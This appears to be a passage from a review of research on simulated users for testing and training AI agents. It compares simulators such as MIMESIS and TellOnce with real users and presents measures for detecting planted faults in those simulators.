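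Phan and colleagues attribute the inflated scores to the models' training as helpful assistants, which makes them more cooperative and explicit than people. They therefore trained a model, MIMESIS, specifically to play users. They trained it on human conversations, including some in which people had reported why they wrote each message, and then in 13 awkward habits drawn from those reports, such as keeping a requirement secret, gradually asking for more, and not answering a clarifying question. On τ-bench, every simulator trained for the role came within 10.3 points of the human success rate, closer than any of the general models. However, the comparison used only one agent, and a similar success rate could hide errors that cancel out if a simulated user is too helpful on some tasks and too difficult on others.

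*MIMESIS* also reports a comparison in which the choice of simulated user for testing hardly mattered. Phan and colleagues trained three versions of an agent: one with GPT-5.5 as the user, one with MIMESIS, and one with MIMESIS plus coaching notes based on the simulated user's private reasoning. They then tested each version with nine other simulated users across eight environments. The average scores were 26.1, 29.5 and 31.1, and the order was the same with all nine users. Each version's score varied by at most about four points between users. This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on one particular language model. But all nine users were language models, so their agreement could come from shared patterns of behavior that people don't have.

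### Comparing simulated users with real ones

*Lost in Simulation* (2026), by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, describes simulated users as "unreliable proxies" for people in its title. According to Zhou and colleagues, it documents differences between agents' success rates with simulated and real users. The τ-bench figures show one such difference. To explain it, researchers have to compare how the two kinds of user behave during the conversation.

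Zheng and colleagues asked 45 people to cook in their simulator with the help of three assistants each, then scored how similar simulated users' behaviour was to theirs on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity was 0.98 for how preferences about interruptions affected requests for guidance, 0.88 for how trust affected disagreement with the assistant, and 0.89 for the length of messages. It was only 0.05 for both how often users spoke and how responsive they were. The simulated users talked far more, possibly because the software repeatedly prompted the language model to choose whether to speak. An assistant tested with simulated users therefore gets more information about what the user is doing and thinking than a real cook would provide.

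The largest comparison, in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), concerns when people criticise and uses logs of real conversations with ChatGPT. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified people's reactions from their messages. In the full data, people criticised the assistant's previous answer in about 14 per cent of cases, praised it in 1.3 per cent, and otherwise continued the conversation. A simulated user that keeps thanking the assistant therefore gives it feedback that real users rarely give. The judges on Mountain Car, by contrast, praised more often than they criticised.

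For the test, Naous and colleagues set aside 4,000 conversations, half of which contained at least one criticism. At each of 9,484 points, they gave a simulator the conversation so far, had it write the next message, and checked whether it criticised the assistant where the person had. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of simulated criticisms that match a real one with the share of real criticisms that the simulator reproduces. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79 out of 100, and a small model with 4 billion parameters scored 57 when only prompted to act as a user. People criticised the assistant at 37 per cent of the test points, so a simulator that criticised it every time would score about 54, barely below the small model. Training the small model on real conversations raised its score to between 69 and 72.

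Gemini's lead calls for some caution because the same model had classified the people's reactions and also judged the simulators' replies. Its estimates of people's satisfaction are even weaker evidence, since most users never said how satisfied they were. To compare the simulators with ratings that people actually gave, Naous and colleagues used 909 conversations from SimulatorArena, an earlier benchmark, in which users had scored an assistant's help with mathematics or writing. The rank correlation between the simulators' ratings and the users' ratings was 0.24 to 0.34 for models that only had a prompt and 0.38 to 0.40 for trained ones, so even the best simulator gave only a rough indication of how satisfied a person had been.

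In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) turn a user's corrections into rules that a coding agent should follow in later tasks. They tested whether the simulated users that supply these corrections object at the same moments as real users, and to the same things. The test used 790 moments from the work of five AI researchers, who had corrected the agent at 357 of them and not at the other 433. The simulated user objected at 95 per cent of the moments when the researcher had, and stayed silent at 94 per cent of the others. Its feedback expressed the preference behind the researcher's correction only 67 per cent of the time.

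The figures for timing depend on how often people correct an agent. Corrections make up 45 per cent of the sample, which may be realistic for coding: Naous and colleagues cite an analysis of coding sessions in which users pushed back 44 per cent of the time. In ordinary chat, where the rate is closer to 14 per cent, the same simulator would make a correction the person would not have made in

0.86 × 0.06 / (0.86 × 0.06 + 0.14 × 0.95) ≈ 28

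per cent of the cases in which it objected.

The content of a correction matters more for *TellOnce*, because its agent learns rules from corrections. In the main experiments, simulated users followed three written profiles of preferences, and the evaluation measured how often the agent later violated the same profiles. On one benchmark, the violation rate was 35 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the best rival method. This shows that the agent can learn from someone who consistently follows a written list. It is less clear how well it would learn from a person whose preferences even the simulator could identify only two-thirds of the time.

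One language model, GPT-6 Luna, wrote the simulated corrections, checked the agent's work against the learned rules during the run, and scored the violations at the end. This creates an overlap like the one in tests with a shared reward. If the model gets a preference wrong, the agent may learn the error and get credit for following it.

### Ten planted faults

The criteria for judging simulators also need testing. Zhou and colleagues replayed real sessions with an intact simulated user and with one to which they had added a known fault, then checked whether the faulty version scored lower under each set of criteria.

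The ten faults cover all three levels. Two distort the ranking of agents, either by favouring one agent or by carrying over a person's annoyance with the original agent to every new one. Three change how users behave as a group, making them approve broken work, stop too early, or state every requirement at the start. The other five change the individual user, who gets a different goal, loses their requirements, writes in another style, writes in another language, or starts debugging for the agent.

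One existing set of criteria comes from *VISTA* (June 2026), by Lu, Shea and colleagues. According to Zhou and colleagues, *VISTA* evaluates whether a simulated user is consistent with its specification, with separate scores for goal, profile and knowledge. Its criteria detected five of the ten faults. The criteria from SimulatorArena and from SWE-Together, a test for coding agents, detected six each, and those from the Sim2Real study detected none. None of the four sets detected favouritism.

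Checking whether a simulated user is consistent with its specification is a poor way to detect one that accepts anything. When Zhou and colleagues compared groups of intact simulated users with groups that approved broken work, even the *VISTA* score that handled this fault best rated the faulty group higher about 99 per cent of the time. This is probably because a user who raises no objections has few opportunities to contradict its profile.

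Zhou and colleagues propose their own measures for each level. For the ranking of agents, a language model labels each reaction of the simulated user, and an agent's score is

(acceptances + stops − corrections − rejections) / all labelled reactions.

The resulting order is then compared with a reference order. For the population, one measure adds up the overlap between what real and simulated users do:

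overlap = 100 × Σₐ min(p_sim(a), p_real(a)),

where p(a) is the share of messages of type a. If real users report bugs in 30 per cent of their messages and refine the request in the rest, and simulated users do so in 10 and 90 per cent, the overlap is 10 + 70 = 80. Other measures at this level compare how users react to the agent's errors and how much of the information comes from the user. For the individual, language models check whether the goal, the requirements, the style and the standards of judgement survived the replay.

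Together, these measures detected all ten faults. The test was easier to pass because the same people chose the faults and the measures, and a fault counted as detected if any single measure fell reliably. The population measures missed one fault, which cut the simulator's sessions short. The intact simulator wrote more messages than real users do, so shorter sessions made it look more realistic, even though it now left before checking the work.

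Some verdicts on individual users are also debatable. A real user who wanted a video channel settled on alternate history, while the simulated version chose internet mysteries. *VISTA*'s goal score was perfect, while the new measure recorded a major change of goal. But the real user had started without a topic and picked one the agent suggested, so they might well have chosen something else with a different agent.

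### Realism or prediction

Zhou and colleagues then applied their measures to six simulators, using 351 real sessions and nine agents. Each level has a score from 0 to 100.

| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Population | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena's | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Profile-based, Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| Profile-based, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile-based, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
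| τ²-bench's | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS | 27 | 82 | 61 |

The simulator that ranked agents most accurately was not the most realistic one. SimulatorArena's simulator put six of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order, and the version based on Sonnet 5 put ten in the wrong order, but this difference is too small to settle which of the two is better. The reference ranking is also indirect, because a language model labelled the real users' reactions it is based on, and the same model labelled the simulated reactions. The profile-based simulators had an advantage at the individual level because each was given the original user's goal, requirements and manner.

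MIMESIS came last overall, although in its own paper it beats the leading commercial models on four user-simulator benchmarks. The tasks differ, and here it received only the agent's text, whereas a person would also open the files. Still, a simulator's success on one set of criteria is weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

A more realistic simulator can be less accurate. Naous and colleagues trained one simulator to produce only a rating before each message, and another to produce a rating plus written thoughts and reactions. The rating-only simulator matched people's criticism better (an F1 score of 76 against 73), although the other wrote more like a person. The rating-only simulator is therefore the better choice for an experimenter who wants to know when users will object.

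Predictive validity seems the right standard for simulated users when the goal is to choose between agents. A simulated user that ranks agents as people would is useful even if it writes stiffly, but a natural-sounding one that approves everything can't help researchers choose. However, researchers can measure predictive validity only for agents that people have already tested, and they want to use the simulator on new ones.

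Suppose agent A succeeds with 70 per cent of real users and agent B with 50 per cent, because B can't find its own bugs. A simulated user that supplies the fixes might raise these figures to 72 and 68. The agents are still in the right order, so the simulator passes a test that checks only ranking. Then a developer adds agent C, which is even worse at finding bugs but excellent at applying fixes. It would succeed with 45 per cent of real users and 74 per cent of simulated ones, so it would rank last with real users but first in the simulation. Checking how much help simulated users give would have revealed the problem before agent C existed.

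A simulator should match real users in what they reveal, when they accept the work and when they give up, because these behaviors can change which agent succeeds. Matching their spelling, slang and message length matters much less, unless the agent responds to those features.

### Training with an imperfect simulator

A simulator that is unreliable for measuring agents can still be useful for improving them. Naous and colleagues trained a small assistant with five combinations of simulated user and reward. The assistant met 28.8 per cent of the requirements on a set of user requests before training and between 39.8 and 41.4 per cent afterwards, depending on the combination. The choice of simulator therefore mattered far less than training with one at all, at least as measured by a language model that checked the requirements.

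Some of these gains are uncertain. After Zheng and colleagues trained an assistant with one version of Gemini as the cook, its success rate rose by 8.9 percentage points with that version and by 3.3 points with the next version. The smaller gain could be due to chance, because there were only 30 test scenarios and results varied considerably between runs. Training did not reliably improve performance on new phone tasks.

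The best evidence comes from the assistant that asks questions about images, because Pranav M R and colleagues trained it only with simulated users and then tested it with people. In a preregistered study, 76 participants completed 456 sessions in which they tried to reproduce a reference image through the assistant. They wrote their own requests and decided when to stop answering questions. The trained assistant produced significantly closer matches with significantly fewer questions than the same assistant before training, and its sessions took less time.

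The simulated user in training was unrealistic because it had a complete written description of the picture and was prompted never to volunteer anything. The gains probably carried over because the assistant had to learn which details are worth asking about, and that depends more on pictures than on the personality of the person answering. Some simulated users also ran out of patience, which gave the assistant a reason to ask the important questions first. Like the simulated user, though, the participants had a picture to match, so the assistant's questions had right answers. Someone who wants "a nice image for a birthday card" may not know whether the car should be red until they see it.
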